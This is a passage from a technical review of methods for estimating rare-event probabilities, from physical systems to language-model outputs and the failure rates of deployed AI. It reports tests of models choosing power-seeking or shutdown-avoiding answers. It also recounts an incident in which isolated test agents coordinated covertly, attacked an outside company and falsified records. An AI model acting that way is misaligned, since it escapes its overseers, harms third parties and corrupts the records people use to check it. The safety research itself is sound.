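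A second kind of error comes from states that the training data do not contain. Take the ball in the double well at $\varepsilon=0.02$, resting near $x=1$. A record of 5,000 time units gets as low as $x=0.4$ about once, and the chance that it includes a switch to the other well is about 0.4%. Imagine networks that learn the drift perfectly wherever the record has data and differ only below 0.4:

| Drift assumed below $x=0.4$ | Least action to the other well | Exponent | Estimated probability of a switch, prefactors aside |
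|---|---|---|---|
| The true drift | 0.25 | 12.5 | Correct |
| Continued along a straight line | 0.285 | 14.2 | 6 times too low |
| Held constant | 0.647 | 32.3 | 400 million times too low |

No test on the record can distinguish these networks. The first 0.176 of the action, from $x=1$ to $x=0.4$, is the same for all three, and the rest depends on how each network extrapolates. This suggests finding the most likely path in the learned model and measuring how much of its action falls outside the region that the training data cover, which takes little computation. In this example, that share is 29% for the true system.

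In the heatwave study by Lancelin and colleagues, the learned weather model's forecasts were good enough to guide the selection, but its own probabilities were already wrong at return periods of decades. Either kind of error could make the probabilities wrong in this way. In that study, the physical climate model could supply the probabilities instead.

When no trusted model is available, one can train several networks that fit the record equally well and compute the probability with each. If the estimates differ by orders of magnitude, the record doesn't determine the tail. Agreement is weaker evidence that it does, since networks with the same design may extrapolate in the same wrong way.

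## The probability of a specified rare output of a language model

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token in its vocabulary a number called a logit. The exponentials of the logits, rescaled to add up to 1, are the model's probabilities for the next token. A program generates an answer by repeatedly picking a token, appending it to the text and running the network again. The weights are known, as with the image classifiers, so the probability of a precisely defined output is a definite number. Most research so far uses outputs that a short program can recognise, such as a particular token.

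### Random inputs and random answers

If the program always picks the token with the largest logit, the same prompt always gives the same answer, so only the prompt can be random. If the program instead draws each token from the model's probabilities, the answer is random even when the prompt is fixed. An output can have an overall probability of one in a million because one prompt in a million always leads to it, or because every prompt leads to it once in a million answers. Repeating a single prompt would eventually produce the output in the second case, but almost never in the first.

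The methods in earlier sections relied on smoothly varying inputs, a score that measures progress, or a short list of most likely routes. Each of the two problems lacks some of these.

| | Random input, deterministic answer | Fixed prompt, random answer |
|---|---|---|
| Available | A score: the target token's logit minus the largest other logit | The exact probability of every answer, and so exact weights |
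| Missing | Smooth inputs, a short list of routes | A score for unfinished answers, a short list of routes |

Replacing one input token with another is a discrete change, so a gradient only approximates its effect. When answers are random, a yes-or-no event such as "the text contains this word" gives every text without the word a score of zero, however close it is to producing the word. The ideal score is again the probability that the event will occur given the text so far. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, explain that this probability can't be computed directly because GPT-2 Small, a model with about 120 million parameters, has some $10^{47}$ possible answers of only ten tokens. The word can also appear at any position after any opening, so the event can occur in a very large number of ways.

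### A benchmark with known probabilities

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, built a benchmark for estimating the probability that a chosen target token gets the largest logit when the input is random. The benchmark uses three small transformer language models with one, two and four layers, each with 512 activations per position and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. Inputs come from eight artificial distributions, such as random English words, fragments of Python code or hexadecimal characters, and the token at each position is drawn independently.

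The reference probabilities for each model and distribution came from $2^{32}$ random inputs, about 4.3 billion. The targets were up to 256 tokens with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. The estimators had about $2^{16}$, or 65,536, runs per target. With that many runs, plain Monte Carlo would produce an average of 0.66 events for a token with probability $10^{-5}$ and 0.00007 for one with probability $10^{-9}$. The reference values are also imprecise near $10^{-9}$, where each is based on about four events and has a relative standard error of 48%.

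### Tilting the input

Two of the estimators use importance sampling. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of an input $x$ and $M(x)$ the target token's logit. The proposal is a tilted distribution,

$$q(x)\propto p(x)\,e^{M(x)/T},$$

where $1/T$ plays the part of the slope $k$ in earlier sections.

The first estimator replaces $M$ with a sum of contributions, one from each position, which it computes from average gradients. The tokens at different positions then remain independent under the tilt and are easy to sample. If the logit were such a sum, this would be the exact tilted distribution. The estimator works poorly if tokens matter only in combination. For example, if the target's logit is high only when the last two input tokens are the same, no single token raises it, so the tilt does not make any token more likely.

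The second estimator keeps the full logit and samples $q$ with a random walk. At each step it uses the gradient to propose a replacement for one token, then accepts or rejects the change by the Metropolis–Hastings rule, which ensures that the visited inputs eventually follow $q$. Wu and Hilton chose $T$ by testing on tokens common enough to count, with probabilities between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-3}$.

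Both estimators have to find inputs that cause the event, which can be practically impossible even when the probability is easy to estimate. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can find an input that gives a specified hash, but treating the output as random gives the right probability, one over the number of possible hashes.

### Extrapolating from activations

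The other two estimators therefore fit a distribution to values computed inside the network on ordinary inputs, and compute the event's probability under that distribution. The simpler one fits a Gaussian to the target's logit minus the largest logit.

The more ambitious one, quadratic logit decomposition, works with the 512 activations from which the network computes its logits:

1. Run $n$ random inputs and record the activations. Rescale them so that all directions are uncorrelated and have variance 1.
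2. Find the shortest vector of rescaled activations that makes the target token win. If the activations were Gaussian, this would be the most likely point.
3. Split each recorded vector into a part $a$ along that direction and the remainder $b$.
4. Combine every $a$ with every $b$, and report the fraction of the $n^2$ combinations in which the target wins.

With $n=65{,}536$ this gives 4.3 billion artificial samples, and sorting the values of $a$ avoids checking each sample individually. If $a$ and $b$ are independent standard normal numbers, the event $a+b\ge6\sqrt2$ has probability $10^{-9}$. The original pairs almost certainly contain no such event, but the recombined pairs contain about four on average. Recombining helps most when both parts contribute equally and adds nothing when only $a$ matters.

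Recombining assumes that $a$ and $b$ are independent, but the rescaling only makes them uncorrelated. For example, suppose $b$ equals $a$ or $-a$ with equal probability. Both are still standard normal and uncorrelated, but the event happens when $b=a$ and $a\ge3\sqrt2$, which has probability $5.5\times10^{-6}$. Recombining would still give $10^{-9}$, about 5,600 times too low. If large values of $a$ and $b$ instead occurred together less often than they would if independent, the estimate would be too high.

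The table converts the logarithmic errors that Wu and Hilton report into typical factors, averaged over the eight distributions.

| Estimator | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same guess for every token | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| Gaussian fit to the logit difference | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Recombined activations | 7.1 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| Input search, positions tilted separately | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
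| Input search by random walk | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.3 |

The Gaussian fit is hardly better than a constant guess. Tilting the positions separately performs worse as layers are added, which Wu and Hilton attribute to larger models being further from linear. Giving the recombination method many more samples did not make it as accurate as the input searches, so its main problem is the independence assumption, not the number of samples. Its practical advantage is that one set of runs covers all 256 target tokens, while an input search has to start again for each token and also needs gradients.

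All these factors are too favourable. Many raw estimates were exactly zero, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a curve, $\hat P\mapsto a\hat P^{\,c}+b$, whose constants they fitted using the true probabilities. They tested the curve on tokens left out of the fit, but someone with a new model would have no true probabilities to fit to.

### Splitting in activation space

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) uses the same models, distributions and reference values, but replaces recombination with adaptive multilevel splitting. This method needs inputs that can be changed in small steps, which is possible with activations but not with text.

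They fit a distribution to the rescaled activations and draw a population from it. Splitting then works as it did for the image classifiers, with the target's logit minus the largest other logit as the score. But the random moves also use the gradient of the fitted distribution, which keeps the activations close to typical ones.

The method estimates a probability under the fitted distribution, so the estimate depends heavily on the tail of the fit. Parulekar and Liu use a Student t distribution for each rescaled activation, because a few activations in language models take very large values. In their tuning runs, a Gaussian gave a median loss 5.1 times higher than a Student t distribution with otherwise the same settings. This compares two versions of their own method and does not measure how much error a Gaussian assumption would cause in other estimators.

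Their fit also treats the 512 rescaled activations as independent, so it can miss activations that become large together. They traced some severe underestimates, mostly on the hexadecimal inputs, to a mismatch in the tails, which more random moves would not have fixed. The algorithm may also reach activations that no text produces, and any probability it assigns to them is spurious.

The input searches, by contrast, often found no input that caused the event for the rarest tokens, and so returned zero. Recombination rarely returned zero but systematically overestimated the probability, especially for the rarest tokens. Splitting was closer to the truth on average, but its errors scattered more from token to token. For the activation methods, this scatter ranged from 0.6 to 3.1 orders of magnitude across cases, far more than the uncertainty of the reference values. An estimator's errors can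 therefore average out over 256 tokens even when its estimate for the token of interest is wrong by a factor of 100.

### How to score an estimate of a tiny probability

Which estimator is best depends on how one scores the errors. Ordinary squared error is useless here, since an estimate of $10^{-6}$ for a true probability of $10^{-9}$ has a squared error of only $10^{-12}$. Wu and Hilton use the Itakura–Saito loss,

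$$\frac{P}{\hat P}-\ln\frac{P}{\hat P}-1,$$

where $P$ is the true probability and $\hat P$ the estimate. It depends only on the ratio of the two. It is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that someone unsure of $P$ gets the lowest expected loss by reporting their mean estimate honestly. An estimate ten times too low costs 6.7 and one ten times too high costs 1.4. An estimate of zero costs infinity, which is why they needed the fitted curve.

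Parulekar and Liu generalise this loss to

$$P^{\alpha-2}\int_P^{\hat P}(t-P)\,(t+\varepsilon)^{-\alpha}\,dt.$$

With $\varepsilon=0$, the loss is the Itakura–Saito loss when $\alpha=2$, and it treats overestimates and underestimates by the same factor equally when $\alpha=\tfrac32$. Higher values of $\alpha$ penalise underestimates more. A small positive $\varepsilon$ keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero, which removes the need for a fitted curve.

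The choice of $\alpha$ can reverse the ranking of two estimators, for example when estimator A is always six times too high and estimator B is five times too high half the time and five times too low the other half.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric loss, $\alpha=\tfrac32$ | 1.72 | 1.37 |
| Underestimates cost more, $\alpha=2$ | 0.96 | 1.60 |

The same reversal occurred in the benchmark. Under the symmetric loss, splitting was the best method on the one-layer and four-layer models and about level with recombination on the two-layer model. With $\alpha=2$, recombination beat splitting because it tends to overestimate, and overestimates rarely incur the large penalties. A bias toward overestimates may be acceptable in a safety audit, but this one happens to result from how the activations depend on each other and is not guaranteed in another model.

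The penalty for a zero estimate also depends on $\varepsilon$, which was $3.5\times10^{-12}$ in the symmetric comparison. With that value, a zero estimate for a probability of $10^{-9}$ receives the same penalty as an estimate about 290 times too high. For a probability of $10^{-5}$, a zero estimate receives the same penalty as one nearly three million times too high. Parulekar and Liu report that the rankings stayed the same when they varied $\varepsilon$ over four orders of magnitude.

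Relative mean squared error, the usual measure in importance sampling theory, has the opposite bias. An underestimate adds at most 1 to it, while an estimate ten times too high adds 81. In a test by Yang and colleagues, an event with probability near $10^{-10}$ had the worst estimates but the largest apparent improvement over plain Monte Carlo by this measure. Yang and colleagues instead repeat each estimate many times and report the error, in orders of magnitude, that 95% of the repetitions stay within. They count an estimate of zero as an infinite error.

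### Tilting whole answers

In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) adapt methods that physicists use for rare trajectories to a language model's random answers to a fixed prompt. They treat each answer as a trajectory with one token per time step. Their model, TinyStories-8M, has 8 million parameters and was trained on simple children's stories. It is small enough that they can generate millions of answers. They study two observables, a standard readability index, whose extreme values indicate text that is very hard to read, and the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole answer.

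With $A(y)$ for the observable of an answer $y$, the tilted distribution is

$$p_k(y)=\frac{e^{kA(y)}}{Z(k)}\,p(y),\qquad Z(k)=\mathbb{E}\big[e^{kA}\big],$$

and $\ln Z(k)$ is the cumulant generating function of $A$. If $A$ is the log-probability, $p_k$ is proportional to $p^{1+k}$, so a positive $k$ favours answers that are likely as a whole.

To sample from $p_k$, one cuts the current answer at a random position and lets the model write a new ending. If the length is fixed, the new answer replaces the old one with probability

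$$\min\big(1,\;e^{k(A_{\text{new}}-A_{\text{old}})}\big).$$

The probabilities of the two endings cancel, so the rule depends only on the observable. It requires no gradient, so the observable can be any number that a program computes from the text.

Dorman and colleagues run this at several values of $k$ and pool the samples. If a share $\alpha_j$ of the pool comes from tilt $k_j$, an answer with observable value $A$ has weight

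$$w=\Big[\sum_j \alpha_j\,\frac{e^{k_jA}}{Z(k_j)}\Big]^{-1}.$$

The constants $Z(k_j)$ are unknown, but each is an average that can be estimated from the weighted pool, so one solves for all of them together. This works if neighbouring tilts produce overlapping values of $A$. If there is a gap, the pool contains no information on the relative sizes of the constants on either side. Many samples within a chain share the same opening, so they carry less information than the same number of independent samples. The error bars come from bootstrap resampling.

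Direct sampling can check the result only where the event is common enough to be counted in the samples. Yang and colleagues note that the far tail, which the method is meant to estimate, has no independent reference value.

### Learning the proposal

Importance sampling of a language model's answers requires a proposal distribution that can generate text. Yang and colleagues use a copy of the model with slightly changed parameters. Changing a single parameter can affect the token probabilities at every position, whatever text precedes it. The importance weight of an answer can still be computed exactly as a product of probability ratios, one per token.

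That product is also the main difficulty. If the proposal gives each of 50 tokens only 10% less probability than the original model does, the answer's weight is already 194. The relative variance of an average over $N$ answers is

$$\frac1N\left[\frac{1-r}{r}+\frac{\chi^2}{r}\right],$$

where $r$ is the probability of the event under the proposal and $\chi^2$ measures how unevenly the proposal has raised the probabilities of the answers that cause the event. Training on the first term alone would concentrate the proposal on a few such answers and leave out the rest.

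Since events are too rare to learn from at first, the training uses a smooth substitute for the event, called a surrogate. For the event "this token appears", the surrogate is the average log-probability that the proposal gives the token at each position. The procedure, called iterative unalignment, repeats the following steps 300 times:

1. Draw 128 answers from the current proposal.
2. Change the weights in the direction that raises the surrogate minus $\lambda$ times a penalty. The penalty is the relative entropy of the proposal's next-token probabilities with respect to the original model's, summed over positions.
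3. Compute the effective sample size of the weights. If it is below a target, increase $\lambda$, and otherwise reduce it.

Afterwards the proposal stays unchanged, and the probability is estimated from new answers sampled from it. When $\lambda$ was fixed at too small a value, the proposal collapsed onto a few answers and the estimates were far too low. When $\lambda$ was too large, the event hardly became more common.

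The surrogate should be high for all the important ways the event can happen, but it does not need to match the event exactly. If it misses some of these ways, the estimate has the same fault as the earlier proposal that covered only one of two routes, and the fault will not show up in the effective sample size. In a small test on five events, the error grew as the event became less like the surrogate's target.

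### Tests down to one in a billion

The tests cover 319 events on GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2, which has about 2.6 billion parameters. In most events, one token appears in an answer of 10, 30 or 50 tokens. In the others, several tokens appear, or a simple word-based text classifier scores the answer above a threshold.

The reference probabilities for single tokens are much more accurate than those in the benchmark for random inputs. The estimator adds up the model's probability for the target token at every position of an ordinary answer until the token appears. The mean of this sum is exactly the probability of the event, and even answers without the token contribute to it. The earlier estimator for heavy-tailed sums avoided drawing the final jump in the same way. With about a million answers, the standard error was 0.74% for the rarest event reported on GPT-2 Small, which had probability $4\times10^{-9}$,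 and 1.3% for an event of probability $1.1\times10^{-9}$ on Gemma-2.

Yang and colleagues count the answers needed for 95% of the estimates to lie within a factor of ten of the truth. This target is lenient, because plain Monte Carlo meets it once it has a 95% chance of sampling at least one event, which takes about $3/P$ answers. The figures below are averages over ten events with probabilities between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-7}$.

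| Model and answer length | Plain Monte Carlo | Learned proposal |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, 10 tokens | 87 million | 349 |
| GPT-2 Small, 50 tokens | 92 million | 1,103 |
| Gemma-2, 10 tokens | 135 million | 1,445 |

These counts leave out training, which took 213 seconds for ten-token answers on GPT-2 Small, as long as drawing about 46,000 plain samples. With training included, the learned proposal still reduced computing time more than 800-fold for this range of probabilities on GPT-2 Small, at every length and accuracy tested, the strictest accuracy being a factor of about three. For common events, training takes more time than it saves. When the event was three given words in a given order, with probability 0.0026, the learned proposal took about 60 times longer than plain Monte Carlo. For an event of the same kind with probability $1.25\times10^{-6}$, it was 35 times faster. The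 gain was smaller for events that allowed the words in any order, because the proposal has to cover more ways for the event to occur.

After training, 128 answers were enough to estimate the probabilities of GPT-2 Small events between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-7}$ to within a factor of 15 (1.2 orders of magnitude) in 95% of cases. Uneven weights probably cause most of this error. In five examples that Yang and colleagues list, the event occurred in 17% to 62% of the proposal's answers. If it occurred in 30% of them and the weights were equal, 128 answers would give a relative error of only 13%.

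For single tokens, the formula used to compute the reference values would be the better estimator. Its standard error of 0.74% with about a million answers corresponds to 66% with 128 answers, and it needs no training. Yang and colleagues deliberately excluded it from their comparison because most events have no such formula. The results therefore show that a learned proposal can estimate probabilities down to $10^{-9}$ when a good surrogate exists. Nobody has yet checked this for a complicated failure whose surrogate is only a guess.

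### Comparison with tilting and splitting

Yang and colleagues also ran the tilting method of Dorman and colleagues on five single-token events, with 128,000 answers for each:

| Reference probability | Tilted answers | Learned proposal |
|---|---|---|
| $6.2\times10^{-4}$ | $6.0\times10^{-4}$ | $6.2\times10^{-4}$ |
| $1.1\times10^{-5}$ | $7.4\times10^{-6}$ | $7.5\times10^{-6}$ |
| $1.8\times10^{-6}$ | 0 | $2.4\times10^{-6}$ |
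| $1.2\times10^{-7}$ | 0 | $9.4\times10^{-8}$ |
| $1.4\times10^{-8}$ | 0 | $1.3\times10^{-8}$ |

The tilting method found no events with probabilities below about $10^{-5}$, although the standard convergence check on its chains detected no problem. The tilts were the same for all five events, from 0.1 to 1, and the score was an average over ten positions, so the tilting was mild. It made the first event only 1.7 times more frequent and the second 5.8 times. At that strength, 128,000 answers would contain only about one event with a probability of $1.8\times10^{-6}$, which weakens the result as evidence against the method. Stronger tilts, chosen for each event, might have done better or might have left the chains stuck, and the comparison does not show which.

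A form of splitting generated many answers in parallel and repeatedly copied the openings that looked most promising, judged by short trial continuations. Over ten events with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-6}$, it was 0.87 times as efficient as plain Monte Carlo, because the copies soon descended from a few openings.

### Harmful outputs near one in ten thousand

Single tokens are convenient for testing but seldom harmful in themselves. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating tail risks in language model output distributions*, estimate how often repeated answers to a fixed query are harmful. They sample from the same model with its internal activations shifted to make harmful answers more common, then correct for the shift with importance weights. According to Yang and colleagues, this method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain Monte Carlo for probabilities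 around $10^{-4}$.

Another language model judges whether an answer is harmful, so the method estimates how often that model labels answers harmful. The estimate is also harder to verify, because no formula gives the true probability and the reference value has to come from counting. The smallest nonzero reference probability was $10^{-4}$, where plain Monte Carlo already needs a million judged answers for 10% accuracy. The method also needs examples of the harmful behaviour to find the shift, and more harmful answers to tune it, so it can't be used for a failure that nobody has seen.

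## Estimating severe failures of deployed systems

The estimators for language models give the probability of one recognisable output, from one model, for a fixed prompt or a stated distribution of prompts. A company about to release a model wants to know how likely it is to do serious harm among all its users over the coming months. To get from one to the other, someone has to take four steps:

1. Define the event, so that a person or a program can decide whether a given run contains it.
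2. Choose the distribution of situations in which the system will run.
3. Combine the probabilities over all the runs.
4. Check the result against evidence that the method did not use.

A mistake in any of these steps goes straight into the answer, and more samples will not remove it.

### Defining the event

Yang and colleagues list failures that would matter even if they happened only once, such as an agent deleting a production database, leaking sensitive data or making an irreversible payment. A program can check whether a database still exists, but it cannot easily check whether an answer gave real help to someone planning an attack. Researchers therefore count something easier to check, and the total depends on what they choose to count.

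*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies a model's measured failure rate by the expected number of queries to get an expected number of incidents. Its broader definitions of failure also include gibberish and answers that should have been refusals, so how much safer one model looks than another depends on the definition. Each model gave 9,000 answers, but to only 90 prompts. If one prompt in 1,000 causes a failure, there is a 91% chance that none of the 90 does, however often the test repeats them.

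Automatic judges add their own errors. Suppose a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, and the true failure rate is $10^{-9}$. The judge then raises 100,000 false alarms for every real failure, so the flagged rate gives almost no information about the true rate unless people review the flagged answers.

### What a clean record proves

The simplest estimate uses no model of the failure. If $N$ independent runs produce no failures, the failure probability is below about $3/N$ with 95% confidence, by the bound given earlier for plain Monte Carlo. If the probability were $3/N$, all $N$ runs would avoid failure only about $e^{-3}$, or 5%, of the time.

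| Failure-free runs | Upper limit on the probability per run | Expected failures at that limit in $10^{10}$ runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $3\times10^{-3}$ | 30 million |
| 1 million | $3\times10^{-6}$ | 30,000 |
| 3 billion | $10^{-9}$ | 10 |

The limit holds only if the test runs resemble real use, the system stays the same, and the testers recognise every failure. If they recognise only half the failures, the limit doubles.

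A rare-event method has to beat this standard. It should give a smaller limit from the same number of runs at the same confidence level, and its extra assumptions should have passed a test.

### Replaying real conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) takes realistic situations from conversations that users had with an earlier OpenAI model. The researchers remove identifying details, keep the opening of each conversation, and have the new model write the next reply. The share of these replies that show an unwanted behaviour is their forecast of how often it will occur after release. Once the model is released, they check the forecast by measuring the same share in real traffic.

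A summary of the work, also titled *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, reports that such forecasts for GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, got the direction of change right 92% of the time when the actual rate of a behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This figure doesn't measure how far off the predicted rates were, but it does come from a comparison with real use.

The method counts events, so, like plain Monte Carlo, it cannot reliably estimate the rate of very rare ones. *OpenAI’s Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026), a news post, puts the limit at one event in 200,000 messages. A behaviour slightly rarer than that could still occur nearly 50,000 times in ten billion messages. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) presents the method as a supplement to red-teaming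 (deliberate attempts to make a model fail) and targeted tests.

### From a thousand queries to a hundred thousand

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to estimate the risk of behaviours too rare to count in tests. For each query $x$, they measure the elicitation probability $p(x)$, the probability that a random answer to that query shows the behaviour. This probability can be small but measurable even if no test answer has shown the behaviour. They then forecast the highest $p(x)$ among many more queries than they tested.

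The forecast takes four steps:

1. Convert each elicitation probability into a score, $\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises with $p$ and has no upper limit.
2. Take the ten highest scores in the test set.
3. Fit a straight line, $\ln S(\psi)=b-c\psi$, where $S(\psi)$ is the fraction of queries with a score above $\psi$.
4. Extend the line to the score that one query in $n$ exceeds, and convert it back to a probability $q(n)$.

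The result is a power law,

$$-\ln q(n)=e^{-b/c}\,n^{-1/c}.$$

For example, suppose the highest elicitation probability is typically $10^{-6}$ among 100 queries and $10^{-4}$ among 1,000. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries then multiplies $-\ln q$ by two thirds. The forecast for the highest probability is 0.002 among 10,000 queries and 0.017 among 100,000.

Fitting a straight line in step 3 assumes that the score has a generalised Pareto tail with shape zero. Extreme value theory also allows two other families of tails. Jones and colleagues justify their choice by an analogy with the way a language model's loss falls during training, which is a reason to try this family but not a derivation. With the shape fixed, only two constants have to be estimated, but ten points are too few to estimate even these precisely. The standard error of the slope $c$ is about 30% at best. If the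 value at 100 queries is right but the exponent $1/c$ is 30% too high or too low, the forecast for 100,000 queries in the example ranges from 0.003 to 0.06.

The tests covered requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 queries for each written by a language model. Most tests used the probability of one specific sentence, or of a keyword in it, because a single run of the network gives that probability exactly. The method used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000. It fits a line to the top ten scores, while the baseline fits a normal distribution to all of them.

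In another set of tests, the queries were 100,000 different sets of instructions for an assistant, each combined with multiple-choice questions. The behaviour tested for was choosing an answer that would gain power, avoid shutdown or copy the model elsewhere.

| Forecast | Mean error of the tail fit, in orders of magnitude | Mean error of the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability, dangerous information | 1.7 | 2.4 |
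| Share of queries above a set probability, dangerous information | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one target output, dangerous information | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Highest probability of a bad choice, single questions | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| The same, combined over ten questions | 0.10 | 0.14 |

The average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for the baseline. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of the forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten. If that figure covers the same forecasts as the average, the other 28% were wrong by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The tail fit underestimated the probability in 34% of cases and the baseline did so in 72%, which matters because an underestimate gives false reassurance.

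The tail fit had little or no advantage on combined scores over ten questions. Its logarithmic error was slightly smaller, but its ordinary error was slightly larger (0.07 against 0.06). Jones and colleagues also ran a more realistic test, sampling whole answers and searching for a keyword anywhere in the text. The error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, but the forecasts extended only to 10,000 queries, and the behaviour was common enough to show up in a few hundred answers per query.

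The third row of the table concerns a risk that can be large even when the highest elicitation probability of any single query is small. If each of 100,000 queries has an elicitation probability of $10^{-5}$, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

All these forecasts cover less than three orders of magnitude, and the larger sets come from the same source as the smaller ones. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend to billions of queries but have not tested this. Dorman and colleagues suggest combining this kind of extrapolation with accurate rare-event estimates for a few prompts. That would help where elicitation probabilities are too small to measure by repeated sampling, but the error from extending the line would remain.

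### A fleet with a few attackers

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, keep the number of queries fixed and vary the users. In their threat model, a fraction $\eta$ of users run an automated attack, in which another language model keeps rewriting its request for up to 20 turns. Everyone else is harmless and contributes nothing. The probability of a successful attack in a random user's turn $t$ is then

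$$P(t)=\eta\times P(\text{success at turn }t\mid\text{attack}).$$

The attacks succeeded in 5% to 25% of cases, so with one attacker per 1,000 users, $P$ lies between $5\times10^{-5}$ and $2.5\times10^{-4}$.

Wang and colleagues estimate the probability of a successful attack by using adaptive splitting on the internal activations of the judge, a model that labels answers as safe or unsafe. The score is the position of those activations along the direction in which they vary most. Splitting gives the probability of a high score, which they multiply by a correction factor. This factor is the share of high scores that are real successes, divided by the share of real successes that have high scores. They estimate both shares from labelled examples.

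The estimates were within 2.6% of the reference values on average. But Wang and colleagues point out that the reference values are uncertain by about 28%, so the true error could be much larger. When they switched to another style of attack, the old correction factor made the estimate 42% too low. A new factor, fitted to labelled examples of the new attack, reduced the error to 3%.

This problem may not need a rare-event method. The event is rare only because the formula multiplies the probability of a common event by a small number, $\eta$, that the analyst chose. Measuring an attack success rate of 5% to within 10% relative error takes about 1,900 attacks, and multiplying by $\eta$ leaves the relative error unchanged. The reference values came from this calculation.

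The larger uncertainties are in the threat model. The estimate is proportional to $\eta$, which nobody knows accurately. Harmless users may also trigger failures. If attacks succeed 10% of the time and one user in 1,000 is an attacker, harmless users double the total if they trigger the failure once in 10,000 turns. A safer formula is $\sum_j w_jp_j$, where $w_j$ is the share of user group $j$ and $p_j$ is its failure rate. Plain counting is enough for groups where failures are common, so rare-event methods are needed only for large groups with very small failure rates.

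Wang and colleagues also prove that, under their assumptions, the estimate is at most 20 times the true probability with 95% confidence. This limits only overestimates, so it gives a lower limit on the risk, but deciding whether to release a model requires an upper limit.

### Ten billion runs

A failure probability of $10^{-9}$ per run sounds negligible, but over $10^{10}$ runs the expected number of failures is

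$$10^{10}\times10^{-9}=10.$$

If the runs are independent and the estimate is correct, the number of failures follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 10. The probability of seeing between 4 and 17 failures is then about 97%, and the chance of seeing none is one in 22,000. If the estimate is ten times too high, the mean is 1 and the chance of seeing no failures is 37%.

Expected values add up whether or not the runs are independent, so dependence alone does not change the expected 10 failures, but it can make them occur together. Suppose the runs come in groups of 1,000 that always fail together. There are $10^7$ groups, so the chance of any failure is only 1%, but if a group fails, there are 1,000 failures at once. If 1,000 agents acting together do more than 1,000 times the harm of one, the expected harm rises even though the expected number of failures does not.

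Contact between runs can also raise the expected number of failures. In the simplest model of contagion, each failing run causes $R$ others to fail on average. The expected number then rises from 10 to 20 if $R=0.5$, and to 100 if $R=0.9$. If $R$ is above 1, one initial failure can spread to a large share of the runs in contact with one another. Testing each run separately measures only the initial failures.

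An incident in July 2026 shows that this can happen with AI agents. It is described in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in a test of hacking ability and intended to keep them isolated from one another. Some of them noticed traces of other agents in shared infrastructure and set up a message board. About 1,200 agents used it, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models. They seem to have done this mainly to find out how the test was scored.

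Almost everything about the incident suggests that the agents' failures were not independent. Many of the agents had the same problem, a task that was impossible by mistake. One agent sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. METR found that the agents together reached milestones that none could have reached alone. The probability of such a failure could therefore be zero for a single isolated agent.

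The unit to test is therefore a whole fleet of agents with the infrastructure they share. Counted this way, the incident is closer to one failure than to 700, and a record without incidents contains far fewer trials. After 100 fleet launches without an incident, the plain upper bound on the probability of an incident is still 3% per launch.

Within the incident, by contrast, agents misbehaved often enough that their rate of misbehavior could be measured without a rare-event method. More than half of the agents on the board joined the attack. About 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained records that an agent had successfully falsified, always on a small scale. At that rate, plain counting over 1,300 independent transcripts would give a relative error of 10%, though the transcripts METR evaluated were not independent. The falsified records also raise a concern about the fourth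 step, because a check against the logs assumes that the system under test cannot alter them.

### What the estimates are good for

Red-teaming can show that a failure is possible but not how often it will occur. Yang and colleagues argue that developers need to know this frequency to decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable, which failures to fix first, and where to put human oversight.

Ranking failures requires less accuracy than the other uses. If one failure has probability $10^{-5}$ and another $10^{-9}$, the estimates will still put them in the right order even if both are wrong by a factor of 50 in opposite directions. Developers can then multiply each estimated probability by a rough figure for the harm and start with the failure that has the largest product.

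Forecasts can also be fairly imprecise and still help in deciding where to test. Jones and colleagues used forecasts, made from data the testers already had, to choose between two models for writing attack queries, one of which was better but cost more to run. Choosing by forecast gave the more effective option 63% of the time, a modest gain over the 54% from always making the more common choice. When the two options differed by more than two orders of magnitude, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

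Setting an upper limit on the remaining failure rate is much harder. For a specified word after a fixed prompt, importance sampling does far better than the $3/N$ limit from $N$ runs without a failure. The two methods that deal with many queries or users have not been shown to improve on that limit. Jones and colleagues leave error bars on their forecasts to future work, and the guarantee from Wang and colleagues is a lower limit. For a severe failure in real use, the defensible upper limit is still $3/N$.

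### Objections and replies

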